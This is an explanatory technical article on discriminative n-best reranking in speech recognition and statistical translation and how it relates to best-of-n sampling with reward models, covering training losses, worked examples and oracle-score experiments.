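# Discriminative n-best reranking in speech recognition and machine translation, and best-of-n sampling

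## Background: choosing one output from a list of candidates

Discriminative n-best reranking is a way to improve the output of a system that turns one sequence into another, such as a speech recogniser or a machine translation program. This baseline system produces a list of complete candidate outputs for one input. A second model, trained separately, scores each candidate, and the one with the highest score becomes the final output. The method is called "discriminative" because the second model learns to separate better candidates from worse ones. It spread through research on parsing, speech recognition and translation between about 2000 and 2005.

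Best-of-n sampling, in use since 2020, works the same way, with a large language model as the baseline system. The language model generates n answers to one request, and a reward model, trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, selects the one to return. Rerankers and reward models are both scorers, which are trained models that assign each candidate a number so that a program can choose between them.

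### How a system of about 2000 found its output

A speech recogniser of that period combined two probability models. The acoustic model gave P(a | w), the probability of the recorded sound a if the speaker had said the word sequence w. The language model gave P(w), the probability of the word sequence itself, whatever the sound. The recogniser then looked for the word sequence with the highest value of

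β log P(w) + log P(a | w)

which is the form that Collins, Roark and Saraclar (2005), in *Discriminative Syntactic Language Modeling for Speech Recognition*, give for it. The positive number β sets how much the language model counts against the acoustic model, and engineers chose it by trial on data kept out of training.

The usual language model was an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the n − 1 words before it. (This n is unrelated to the length of an n-best list.) A trigram model, with n = 3, uses only the previous two words. In "the letters from the bank were late", it estimates the probability of "were" from "the bank" alone, without using the plural subject "letters".

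Statistical translation worked in much the same way. *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Gildea and colleagues, 2004) started from a Chinese–English system that split the Chinese sentence into phrases, reordered them and translated each one with a template. The templates were learned from translated text containing about 170 million English words. The system scored a translation e of a sentence f with a weighted sum, λ₁h₁(e, f) + λ₂h₂(e, f) + …, where each feature h measures some property of the pair. The features included the probability of the chosen phrase translations, the distance that phrases had moved, the length of the output and four trigram language models. The output often had obvious faults, such as a missing main verb. *Syntax for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004), the same group's final report on the summer workshop where they did this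 work, attributes the bad grammar to the fact that only local n-gram models and simple alignment models influenced it.

Recognizers used models with such short contexts because of the search. The number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with the length of the utterance, so no program could score them all one by one. Instead, the program built transcripts from left to right and discarded most of the partial ones. This takes less computation with a trigram model. If two partial transcripts cover the same stretch of sound and end in the same two words, the model assigns the same probability to whatever words follow, so the program can drop the less probable transcript.

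A rule about the whole sentence makes a left-to-right search less efficient. Collins and Koo's *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing* (2005) gives an example from part-of-speech tagging, the labelling of words as nouns, verbs and so on. Almost every sentence contains a verb, so a tagger should favour label sequences that include one. A tagger that works from left to right must then keep track of whether a verb has already occurred, and the obvious way of doing this doubles the number of states in the model. A program that has the complete sequence can apply the same rule as a feature whose value is 1 if the sequence contains a verb and 0 otherwise.

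### The second pass

Speech researchers reached this arrangement around 1990. Chow and Schwartz, in *The N-Best Algorithm* (1989), wanted to connect the speech recogniser of their company, BBN, to programs that analysed grammar and meaning. Using all this knowledge in one search would have made the search space huge and required every component to predict the next word from the words to its left. They proposed to first apply the powerful models that needed little computation, keep the N most probable complete sentences, and then use the models that needed more computation to rescore or filter that short list.

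The plan depended on the correct sentence being on the list. In their test of 215 sentences, with a fairly weak statistical grammar, the correct sentence ranked 1.8 on average and was in the top 24 for 99% of the sentences. Without any grammar, it was missing from a list of 100 about a fifth of the time. In one of their sample lists, for the spoken sentence "Set chart switch resolution to high", the recogniser put "Set charts which resolution to five" first and the correct sentence fifth. Their exact algorithm needed a lot of computation. A year later, Schwartz and Austin's *Efficient, High-Performance Algorithms for N-Best Search* described an approximation that needed about a tenth as much and performed as well.

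Convenience mattered as much as accuracy, because the first pass handed the second only a few lines of text with scores, and separate groups could build the components on different machines. Ostendorf, Kannan and colleagues, in *Integration of Diverse Recognition Methodologies Through Reevaluation of N-Best Sentence Hypotheses* (1991), used this to combine BBN's recogniser with a Boston University acoustic model that scored each speech sound as a whole and was too slow for a full search. BBN's recogniser supplied the 20 best sentences for each utterance, and the Boston model rescored them. A weighted sum then combined the two acoustic scores, the grammar score, the number of words and the number of speech sounds. On a test set from 1989, the best combination got 79.3% of sentences right, against 75.7% for BBN's scores with tuned weights. The gain did not carry over to a test set from 1991,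 with weights tuned on the older set, no grammar scores and a simpler version of the Boston model. Both systems got 73.0% of sentences right, and the combination made slightly more word errors.

A second pass cannot return a sentence that the first pass left out. Researchers therefore report an oracle score, the quality they would reach if they always chose the best candidate in every list. For speech, they usually measure quality by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. For translation, they usually use BLEU, which counts how many of the short word sequences in a translation also occur in human reference translations and penalizes output that is too short. No fixed BLEU score counts as good. When Och and colleagues scored human translations against three other human translations, they got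 35.8%, and their baseline system got 28.3% on the same scale.

Keeping a lattice instead of a list can raise the oracle score. A lattice, or word graph, is a network of words in which every path from start to end is one candidate. Because paths share words, a small lattice can hold an enormous number of candidates. In *Corrective Language Modeling for Large Vocabulary ASR with the Perceptron Algorithm* (2004), Roark, Saraclar and Collins reported an oracle word error rate of 16.7% for lists of 1,000 and 12.2% for lattices on their training data, which consisted of telephone conversations. But a program can score all the paths of a lattice efficiently only with local features such as n-grams, which gives up the main advantage of the second pass. In their experiments, using lattices also gave almost no improvement over lists of 1,000. In *Discriminative n-gram language modeling* (2006), Roark,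 Saraclar and Collins considered this encouraging for anyone who wanted to try richer features.

### Learned rerankers, 2000–2005

The 1991 reranker had five weights, while rerankers a decade later had up to a million or more, learned from large numbers of candidates whose quality was known. Collins introduced this kind of model for parsing in 2000. In a fuller account in 2005, Collins and Koo combined the baseline parser's probability with about 500,000 features of parse trees, which raised accuracy on a standard measure of correctly recovered phrases from 88.2% to 89.75%. By then the approach had also carried over to speech recognition and machine translation, as they expected it to.

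For translation, Och and colleagues took the 1,000 best candidates for each sentence and tested features ranging from word statistics to full parse trees. They chose reranking over a new search algorithm because efficient search with long-range dependencies is a research topic in itself, whereas a new reranking feature only requires a program that computes one number per candidate. A large team could test hundreds of features at once on the same lists. The best combination raised BLEU from 31.6% to 32.9%. *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation* (Shen, Sarkar and Och, 2004) applied two new learning algorithms to the same kind of list.

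For speech, Collins and colleagues parsed each of 1,000 candidate transcripts and counted grammatical patterns in the parse trees. Word error rate on a test set of telephone conversations fell from 36.4% to 35.2%.

These gains are modest, and the features that had motivated the method account for little of them. In the speech experiment, 0.9 of the 1.2 points came from plain n-gram counts, the same kind of information that the baseline's language model already used; grammatical features added 0.3. In the translation experiment, no grammatical feature gave a statistically significant gain by itself. The only feature that did was a simple table of which words tend to translate which, applied to the whole sentence without regard to word order. It seemed to correct the baseline's tendency to drop content words. So a good part of the benefit, at least in speech, came from how researchers trained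 the scorer and did not depend on features that look at the whole sentence.

Reranking also gained less over a strong baseline. By 2003 a good recogniser already made several passes before any reranking. The AT&T system that Roark and colleagues used in their 2006 paper adapted to the speaker after a first pass, built lattices with a trigram model, and rescored them with a six-gram model and then with finer acoustic models. Their learned scorer cut word error rate by 1.8 points on a single-pass version of the system (39.2% to 37.4%) and by 0.9 points on the full system (28.9% to 28.0%).

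### Language models and reward models

The language models of the 2020s are neural networks that give a probability for the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it. If x is the user's request and y the answer, the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

To write an answer, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. A second run gives another answer.

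Such a model can use everything it has written so far, so the old reason for a second pass largely no longer applies. However, probable text is still not always good text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a model trained to predict text and then to imitate good answers may still give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe ones. Asking people to write ideal answers is expensive, and people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. Developers therefore collect such comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which is commonly a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number.

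In the standard procedure, developers then use the reward model to retrain the language model. Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model. It draws n independent answers to the same request, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, call such procedures "meta-generation", meaning programs that call a language model as a black box and work on its outputs. They note that this research is widely accessible because researchers often don't need to see the model's internals. Chow and Schwartz recommended the n-best list for similar reasons in 1989.

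### The shared decision rule

Write GEN(x) for the set of candidates that the baseline system supplies for the input x. This is the notation of Collins and his co-authors. Both methods then return

ŷ = argmax score(x, y), over all y in GEN(x)

or in words, the candidate y with the highest score. In the rerankers for speech, the score was a weighted sum of features. One feature was the baseline's own log-probability, and each of the others was a count, for instance of how often a certain three-word sequence occurs in the transcript.

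In an invented example of the rule, a speaker says the eight-word sentence "the letters from the bank were late again". The recogniser returns four candidates, each with a log-probability as its baseline score, so the score closest to zero is the best. The scorer has one feature of its own, which adds 2.0 if the subject and verb agree in number.

| Candidate | Baseline score | Agreement | Scorer's total | Word errors |
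|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the letters from a bank was late again | −40.1 | 0 | −40.1 | 2 |
| B: the letters from a bank were late again | −41.0 | +2.0 | −39.0 | 1 |
| C: the letter from the bank was late again | −41.8 | +2.0 | −39.8 | 2 |
| D: the letters from the bank were late again | −42.6 | +2.0 | −40.6 | 0 |

The baseline ranks A first because "bank was" is a likely pair of words, and A's word error rate is 2/8, or 25%. The reranker ranks B first, with an error rate of 12.5%. The oracle choice is D, which has no errors, but the reranker doesn't rank D first because its one feature doesn't distinguish "a" from "the". If the weight had been below 0.9, A would have stayed on top. Researchers set such weights on a development set, which they keep separate from the test set on which they report results.

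Without the baseline score, the scorer in this example could not choose at all, because B, C and D would tie. A reward model has to manage without that help. This is one of four places where the two methods can differ:

| | Reranking, 2000–2005 | Best-of-n sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the candidates | The n most probable outputs that a search finds | n independent random draws, possibly with repeats |
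| Training signal | Closeness to a human transcript or translation | People's choices between two answers |
| Form of the scorer | Usually a weighted sum of features | A neural network, commonly a language model itself |
| Baseline's own probability | Normally part of the score | Not part of the score |

Even in best-of-n sampling, the baseline's probability affects the result, since an answer to which the language model assigns a very low probability will seldom appear among n draws. But the reward model alone determines which of the sampled answers is chosen, so the result also depends heavily on what the reward model learned in training.

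## How the scorer is trained: reference texts and human comparisons

Rerankers and reward models both learn from comparisons between candidates for the same input. Training adjusts the scorer until better candidates tend to score higher than worse ones. People make the comparisons for a reward model, while a program makes them for a reranker by measuring each candidate against a reference, which is a transcript, translation or parse tree that a person produced beforehand. The training formulas differ less than the sources of the comparisons, since the usual reward-model loss is one that parsing researchers were already using in the 1990s, applied to a list of two candidates.

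A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible, and nearly all the losses in this section depend on one quantity. Write s(y) for the score of candidate y, which in a reranker is the weighted sum w · Φ(x, y) of its features Φ(x, y). Write y* for the best candidate in the list. The margin of y* over a rival y is

M(y) = s(y*) − s(y)

and a positive margin means that the scorer puts the two in the right order.

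Since the correct output may be missing from the n-best list, Collins and Koo used the parse that agreed most with the hand-annotated tree as the target y*, and Roark and colleagues used the transcript with the fewest word errors.

### Separating the best candidate from the rest

The most direct loss would be the number of ranking errors, meaning rivals whose margin is zero or negative. But this count changes in jumps as the weights change, and minimizing such a count is computationally intractable in general. For the parse reranker that he introduced in 2000, Collins replaced it with the exponential loss used in boosting, a family of learning algorithms that combine many weak predictors into a strong one:

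ExpLoss = Σ e^(−M(y)), summed over all rivals y in all lists

A rival that ties with y* or outranks it adds at least 1 to this sum, so the loss is never smaller than the number of ranking errors. The four invented transcripts from the background section have baseline scores of −40.1 for A, −41.0 for B, −41.8 for C and −42.6 for D, the correct one. Before any other feature has a weight, D's margins over A, B and C are −2.5, −1.6 and −0.8. The loss is 12.2 + 5.0 + 2.2 = 19.4, mostly from A.

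In Collins and Koo's reranker, each feature apart from the baseline's log-probability is 1 if the parse tree contains a certain pattern, such as a particular grammar rule, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm changes one weight per round. For each feature it adds up W⁺, the part of the loss that comes from pairs in which only the best parse has the feature, and W⁻, the part from pairs in which only the rival has it. The change of weight that lowers the loss most is

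½ log(W⁺ / W⁻)

and the loss then falls by (√W⁺ − √W⁻)². With W⁺ = 8 and W⁻ = 2, for example, the weight rises by 0.69 and the loss falls by 2. The algorithm picks the feature with the largest drop, updates its weight and starts again. (A small smoothing constant keeps the formula finite when W⁻ is zero.)

Collins and Koo ran this on about a million parses of 36,000 newspaper sentences. The model that did best on the development set came after 90,386 rounds and had nonzero weights for 11,673 of the 500,000 features. It raised parsing accuracy from 88.2% to 89.75%. They also found it useful to multiply each term of the loss by the difference in quality between the best parse and the rival, so that the model was penalized more for confusing the best parse with a terrible one than with a near miss. On the development set, the weighted loss improved the baseline's score by 1.86% and the unweighted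 loss by 1.78%. The gain from weighting is small, but it needs no extra data, since each rival's quality can be measured against the reference.

The perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s, is simpler. It goes through the training inputs one at a time. For each input x it finds z, the candidate with the highest score under the current weights. If z is the best candidate, nothing changes. Otherwise the algorithm adds the features of the best candidate to the weights and subtracts those of the wrongly chosen one:

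w ← w + Φ(x, y*) − Φ(x, z)

A feature that the two candidates share cancels out. Researchers choose the number of training passes using held-out data. The final scorer uses the average of all the weight vectors from training, which usually works better than the last vector alone.

The perceptron provably stops making mistakes on the training data if some weight vector of length 1 gives every best candidate a margin of at least δ over all its rivals. If the feature vectors of a best candidate and a rival are never more than R apart, the algorithm makes at most R²/δ² mistakes, however many passes it takes. The number of candidates does not appear in this bound, which Roark and colleagues considered important for speech because lattices hold so many candidates. They also noted that larger candidate sets may in practice be harder to separate, which would make δ smaller or mean that no such weight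 vector exists.

Their second training method turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = e^(s(y)) / Σ e^(s(y′)), where the sum runs over all candidates y′ for x

It then looks for the weights that maximize

Σ log p(y* | x) − ‖w‖² / (2σ²)

The first term is the log-likelihood of the best candidates. The second is a regularization penalty on large weights, which limits overfitting. The researchers set the penalty's strength, σ, using a development set. Since the function has no local optima other than the global one, a standard optimizer can find the best weights.

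A gradient step on this function resembles a perceptron update. For each input, the weight of a feature moves by its value in the best candidate minus its average value over all candidates, weighted by their current probabilities. (The penalty also pulls each weight towards zero.) In the example, the baseline scores alone give A a probability of 0.60, B 0.24, C 0.11 and D 0.05. The perceptron would subtract only A's features, while the likelihood method subtracts the average of all four candidates' features, weighted by these probabilities, so lower-ranked candidates also affect the update.

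This extra information helped in speech recognition. The perceptron alone cut the single-pass system's word error rate by 1.3 points, and regularized likelihood cut it by another 0.5, for a total of 1.8. The two methods worked best in sequence. The training data contained about 45 million different n-grams, and likelihood training converged very slowly even on a subset of 12 million. The perceptron needed only a couple of passes and gave weights to about 1.5 million n-grams, which Roark and colleagues then used as the starting point for likelihood training.

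Collins and Koo had also tried the likelihood loss for parsing, without the penalty and with their one-feature-per-round procedure. On a subset of their data, 3,500 rounds took 20 hours with the likelihood loss, while 10,000 rounds took 40 minutes with the exponential loss. Accuracy was similar, and they chose the exponential loss mainly to save computing time.

### Why translation needed other methods

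All three of these methods assume that each list has one best candidate, which is doubtful in translation. Shen and colleagues pointed out that a Chinese sentence comes with several acceptable human translations. If one candidate is close to the first translator's version and another is close to the second's, it is hard to say which is better. The lists are also much longer. Shen and colleagues needed about 1,000 candidates per sentence to get a reasonable improvement, while the parsing data averaged 27. Many of the 999 candidates treated as wrong are then good translations, and a scorer that learns only to separate one candidate from the rest learns nothing about the differences among the 999.

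The measure of quality causes a further problem, because BLEU applies to a whole test set. It is

BLEU = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4) × brevity penalty

where pₙ is the share of all n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the references. A single sentence often has no four-word sequence in common with any reference, and its own BLEU is then zero however good it is. Researchers can smooth the counts to get a usable score per sentence, but the average of such scores is not a very accurate approximation of BLEU for the whole set, according to Neubig and Watanabe (2016), in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*.

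Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, avoided both problems by tuning the weights on the final measure itself. His method does not need to know which candidate is best. For any set of weights, a program can pick the top candidate for every development sentence, put these together and compute their BLEU. Training looks for the weights that make

1 − BLEU(top candidates under w)

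as small as possible. This function is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so ordinary gradient methods are useless. In the background example, the number of word errors drops from two to one when the agreement weight passes 0.9, but moving the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 changes nothing.

If only one weight varies, or all the weights move along a straight line, each candidate's score changes linearly with the distance moved. The top candidate for a sentence can change only where the lines of two candidates' scores cross. The method finds all these crossing points for all the development sentences, computes BLEU once for each interval between them, and moves the weights to the interval with the best BLEU. It then repeats the search in another direction. Each search along a line is exact, but the final weights may not be the best overall. Neubig and Watanabe describe direct minimization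 of error as perhaps the most common choice in the translation systems of their time, but difficult with many features.

Shen and colleagues kept the pairwise approach but changed which pairs are compared. They ranked the 1,000 candidates for each sentence by quality. Their splitting algorithm treats the top 300 as good and the bottom 300 as bad, and ignores the rest. Whenever a good candidate fails to outscore a bad one by a fixed margin τ, the algorithm adds the difference of their features to the weights, as the perceptron does. This avoids relying on a single best translation, but it treats the 1st and 300th candidates as equally good.

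Their other algorithm, ordinal regression with uneven margins, tries to preserve more of the order. It uses a pair only if the ranks are far enough apart to be reliable. The rank number of the better candidate must be at most half that of the worse one, with at least 20 ranks between them. Ranks 5 and 30 form a pair, but 100 and 150 do not. The required margin also depends on the ranks i and j:

required margin = τ · g(i, j), where g(i, j) = 1/i − 1/j

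The value of g is 0.97 between ranks 1 and 30 but only 0.03 between ranks 21 and 50. It is larger near the top of the list because the system outputs only one translation, and mistakes lower down usually don't change which one. When a pair falls short of its required margin, the algorithm adds g(i, j) times the difference in features to the weights, so corrections are also larger near the top.

The large number of pairs makes them hard to store. Shen and Joshi (2005), in *Ranking and Reranking with Perceptron*, calculated that storing every pair for 1,000 sentences with 1,000 candidates each and 20 features would take about 40 gigabytes. Their program therefore forms pairs during training instead of storing them. It scores each candidate once, compares the scores, and applies all the corrections for a sentence together.

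Shen and colleagues tested both algorithms on the lists from the 2003 summer workshop. They trained the weights on 993 development sentences and measured BLEU on 878 test sentences. The simplest scorer had the six baseline features, and the second added four more, including the word-translation table that had helped most at the workshop. In the last column, minimum error training used the workshop's combination of about a dozen features, while the new algorithms used the baseline features and the 14 others that had scored best individually.

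| BLEU on the test set, % | 6 features | 10 features | Larger combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum error rate training | 31.6 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
| Splitting | 31.7 | 32.8 | 32.6 |
| Ordinal regression, uneven margins | 31.4 | 32.7 | 32.9 |

None of the differences between the algorithms is significant, because the 95% confidence interval is about 0.9 points in either direction. The workshop team had measured the individual features on the same test sentences, so the two scores for the 20-feature scorers are probably slightly too high. Pairwise training could match direct tuning on BLEU with a modest number of features, but both new algorithms did worse when the researchers added many weaker features.

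Shen and Joshi added an experiment a year later that gives stronger evidence for their diagnosis. They trained a perceptron the old way, to separate the single best translation from the rest, with the same 20 features. It reached 30.9%, against 32.6% for splitting and 32.9% for ordinal regression. It also fell below the 31.6% that minimum error training had reached with the baseline features alone.

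In parsing, where each sentence has one reference tree, the old approach of separating the best parse from the rest worked well, with an accuracy of 89.5% in the experiments. Using all pairs raised accuracy to 89.8% when the margins were uneven, so that comparisons near the top of the ranking counted for more. With equal margins, accuracy fell to 88.0%, slightly worse than not reranking at all, because the scorer used much of its limited capacity to order bad parses correctly.

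### Learning from people's choices

A request to a language model usually has no reference answer to measure against. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of answers from several language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered with the name Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, but this choice alone doesn't show whether the correct name, the fuller sentence or the advice was the reason.

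To learn from such choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer y to a request x a hidden value r(x, y), its reward, and says that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^(r(x, y₁)) / (e^(r(x, y₁)) + e^(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. (It is unrelated to the σ in the penalty on large weights.) If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. If one answer's reward is 2 higher, the probability that people prefer it is 88%.

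Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Now write M for the difference r(preferred) − r(rejected), which is the same margin as before. Then

−log σ(M) = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−M))) = log(1 + e^(−M))

The likelihood loss for reranking, without its penalty term, has almost the same form. If we divide the top and bottom of the fraction for p(y* | x) by e^(s(y*)), we get

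−log p(y* | x) = log(1 + Σ e^(−M(y))), summed over all rivals y

With a single rival, the likelihood loss is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss. Collins and Koo credit parsing work from 1994 and 1999 with using the likelihood loss for lists. The exponential loss for a list is the sum inside the logarithm, and it is close to the likelihood loss when M is large and positive, because log(1 + e^(−M)) and e^(−M) are then nearly equal.

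| Method | Loss, or rule for an update | Comparisons it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting | Σ e^(−M) | Best candidate against each rival |
| Conditional likelihood | log(1 + Σ e^(−M)), plus a penalty | Best candidate against all rivals together |
| Perceptron | Update if M < 0 | Best candidate against the current top scorer |
| Splitting | Update if M < τ | Each of the top 300 against each of the bottom 300 |
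| Ordinal regression | Update if M < τ · g(i, j) | Pairs with ranks far enough apart |
| Minimum error rate training | 1 − BLEU | None; it measures the chosen outputs |
| Bradley–Terry | log(1 + e^(−M)) | Preferred answer against rejected answer |

When the score is a weighted sum, every margin in the table is

M = w · (Φ(better) − Φ(worse))

so the algorithm in effect classifies differences between feature vectors. Shen and Joshi rewrote Collins's boosting loss in this way in 2005. Liu and colleagues make the same observation about reward models, noting that a reward model of this linear form is logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, on feature differences.

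The training data also do not fix the absolute level of a score, because adding 100 points to every candidate for one input leaves all the margins for that input unchanged. If an answer to one question gets a reward of 3 and an answer to another gets 2, the first answer is therefore not necessarily better. This does not matter in reranking or best-of-n sampling, which compare candidates only for the same input.

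### One step of each on the same pair

This example uses two of the invented transcripts, A ("the letters from a bank was late again") and D ("the letters from the bank were late again"). The features are the counts of all two-word sequences, and their weights start at zero. The baseline scores, −40.1 for A and −42.6 for D, have a fixed weight of 1. D is correct, and a person comparing them would also prefer it. A reward model would normally have no baseline score, but keeping it here lets both methods start from the same margin, −2.5 (D's score minus A's).

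The perceptron picks A, which is wrong, so it adds D's features to the weights and subtracts A's. "The letters", "letters from" and "late again" occur in both and cancel out. The weights of "from the", "the bank", "bank were" and "were late" rise by 1, and those of "from a", "a bank", "bank was" and "was late" fall by 1. D's score becomes −42.6 + 4 = −38.6 and A's becomes −40.1 − 4 = −44.1.

For Bradley–Terry, a gradient step with step size 1 changes the weights by

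(1 − σ(M)) · (Φ(D) − Φ(A))

The update has the same direction as the perceptron's, but it is multiplied by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. Here that probability is 1 − σ(−2.5) = 0.924, so the same eight weights move by 0.924 instead of 1.

| | Perceptron | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of D over A before the step | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Change in each of the eight weights | 1 | 0.924 |
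| Score of D afterwards | −38.6 | −38.9 |
| Score of A afterwards | −44.1 | −43.8 |
| Margin afterwards | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Change in each weight if the same pair comes again | 0 | 0.007 |

The two steps are almost the same when the scorer is clearly wrong. Once the scorer is right, the perceptron stops updating it, while Bradley–Terry training continues to widen the margin by smaller and smaller amounts. If the scorer had initially given A and D equal scores, the Bradley–Terry factor would have been 0.5.

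### What changes with human comparisons

People disagree about which answer is better, and the same person may choose differently on another day. If 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B, then over many judgements the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the reward difference is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. The size of this margin therefore reflects how strongly people agree. By contrast, a fixed reference and a fixed measure of quality always rank two candidates the same way. If the features can separate the candidates, the likelihood loss without its penalty would keep falling as the margin grew without limit.

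Disagreement also makes the choice of loss matter more than it did in parsing. If the scorer rates one answer 5 points above another and a person picks the lower-rated one, the exponential loss for that pair is 148 and the Bradley–Terry loss is 5.0. With exponential loss, a few careless or unusual judgements could dominate training.

A reference also yields many more comparisons than a single human judgement does. Once translators had produced references for the 993 development sentences, a program could rank every candidate, and the splitting algorithm could draw up to 90,000 pairs from each list, or about 89 million in all. They could do the same for a new list from an improved baseline without further human work. For a reward model, a person has to choose between the two answers in each new pair.

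For the same reason, minimum error rate training has no direct counterpart for reward models. Each change of weights may bring a different candidate to the top, and the method must then measure that candidate's quality. This takes a fraction of a second with a reference, but if the measure were human judgement, somebody would have to assess the newly selected answers at every step.

The standard Bradley–Terry loss also lacks the uneven margins of Shen and colleagues. It gives a comparison between two poor answers the same weight as one between two excellent answers, although best-of-n sampling returns only the top answer. A single pair does not show where its two answers would rank in a longer list. The parsing result with equal margins suggests that equal weighting could reduce accuracy, but that experiment used a linear scorer, which may have to give up accuracy at the top of the list to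 get the order right lower down. A large neural network has more freedom to order both parts of the list correctly.

The last big difference is that a reward model computes its own features, whereas in parsing, researchers wrote templates for patterns in trees and a program generated the 500,000 features from them. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a language model turns the request and the answer into a long list of numbers φ(x, y), and a final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum, r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y). For LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. If only the weights η changed in training, this would be the linear reranker again. In practice developers train the whole network, so each comparison changes both the weights and the features. The optimizer is then no longer guaranteed to reach the best possible setting, as it was with the more convenient linear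 versions.

A reward model also learns its own features, whereas the speech reranker could learn only from the n-grams and grammatical patterns that its designers chose to count. The reward model can use any property of an answer that the network can represent and that tends to go with people's choices, whether or not people chose the answer because of it.

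## What longer lists bring: the best candidate available and the candidate chosen

Adding candidates to a list can never lower its oracle score, because the best of the old candidates is still available. But the output can get worse, because the scorer may rank a worse new candidate above the one it chose before. Researchers therefore track the quality of the chosen candidate alongside the oracle score as lists grow. In experiments from both periods, the oracle score often keeps rising long after the chosen candidate has almost stopped improving.

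### The oracle score and its references

Och and colleagues measured the oracle score of their Chinese–English system before they decided how many candidates to rerank. This is the highest BLEU score that any combination of candidates could reach over the whole test set. The system produced 16,384 candidates for each sentence, and each of the 878 test sentences had four human reference translations. They used a greedy search to find the best combination, so the score they found may be slightly below the true maximum.

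Och and colleagues computed the oracle in two ways. In the first, which is the usual method, they used the same references to choose the candidates and to judge the result. In the second, a "round-robin" oracle, they chose the candidates by one reference and judged them by the other three. They did this for each of the four references in turn and averaged the results.

| Candidates per sentence | BLEU, %: four references, used for both | BLEU, %: three references, also used for choosing | BLEU, %: three references, a fourth used for choosing |
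|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 34.5 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 37.3 | 33.2 | 29.9 |
| 64 | 38.7 | 35.6 | 30.6 |
| 256 | 42.8 | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| 1,024 | 45.3 | 40.0 | 31.7 |
| 4,096 | 47.3 | 41.8 | 32.0 |

When all four references are used both to pick the best candidate and to score it, choosing from 1,024 candidates raises BLEU by 13.7 points. The team's best reranker, using lists of 1,000, reached 32.9%, a gain of 1.3 points. On these figures, it achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain.

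However, the 13.7 points overstate the improvement that was available. A candidate's BLEU depends partly on its quality and partly on whether it happens to use the same words as the reference translators. When the same references are used both to select the best of 1,024 candidates and to score it, chance word matches count as improvement. Human translations scored 35.8% against three references, and the oracle passed that level with 256 candidates, yet it is hard to believe that a system whose output often lacked a main verb had better-than-human translations in its lists.

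Scoring the chosen candidates against references that were not used to choose them removes most of the luck, and the gain at 1,024 candidates falls from 11.7 points to 3.4. Part of this drop may also arise because a choice based on one reference uses less information than a choice based on three or four, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. Even so, 3.4 points is a more realistic target for a scorer that has no access to references. The reranker's gain of 1.3 points is roughly a third of that, after allowing for the different number of references. The round-robin oracle also gives less reason to lengthen the list, since going from 1,024 to 4,096 candidates adds only 0.3 points, compared with 1.8 when the same references are used for both choosing and scoring.

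### Lists of 100,000 candidates

Och and colleagues thought that their lists of 1,000 candidates might have limited the gains from reranking. In *Are Very Large N-best Lists Useful for SMT?*, Hasan, Zens and Ney (2007) tested lists of up to 100,000 with a Chinese–English statistical machine translation (SMT) system at RWTH Aachen University. They extracted the candidates from word graphs with a shortest-paths algorithm. Many paths give the same sentence divided into different phrases, so their program computed 7.4 million paths per sentence on average to produce these lists of distinct translations, which took about 100 seconds per sentence.

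The oracle score was the BLEU of the set formed by taking, for each sentence, the candidate with the fewest word errors against the references. This is easier than searching for the set with the highest BLEU, and it gives a lower bound on the true oracle score.

| Candidates per sentence | Oracle BLEU on development data, % | Gain from the tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.1 | |
| 10 | 38.8 | 2.7 |
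| 100 | 41.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 43.3 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 44.4 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 45.3 | 0.9 |

Increasing the list from 10,000 to 100,000 candidates per sentence improves the oracle by 0.9 points. When Hasan and colleagues ignored word order in counting errors, the oracle error rate was 42.0% with 10,000 candidates and did not improve with 100,000.

Their reranker combined the baseline's score with other features, including several language models trained on up to 2.5 billion words, a sentence-length model, and the word-translation table that had helped Och and colleagues most. With 10,000 candidates, it raised BLEU on the development set from 36.1% to 37.7%, a gain of 1.6 points out of the oracle's 8.3. Tuning on 60,000 candidates, the most that fitted into 16 gigabytes of memory, added another 0.1 points. On a separate test set, where the baseline scored 31.5%, the gain was only about 0.5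 points. Roark and colleagues had seen a similar levelling off in speech recognition, where lists of 1,000 candidates helped about as much as lattices that held far more.

To find out whether the problem lay in the lists or the scorer, Hasan and colleagues added the human reference translations to the lists. The scorer ranked fewer than a quarter of them first. So even if the baseline system had produced a perfect translation, the reranker would usually have chosen another candidate. They concluded that large lists needed models that were better at distinguishing good candidates from bad ones.

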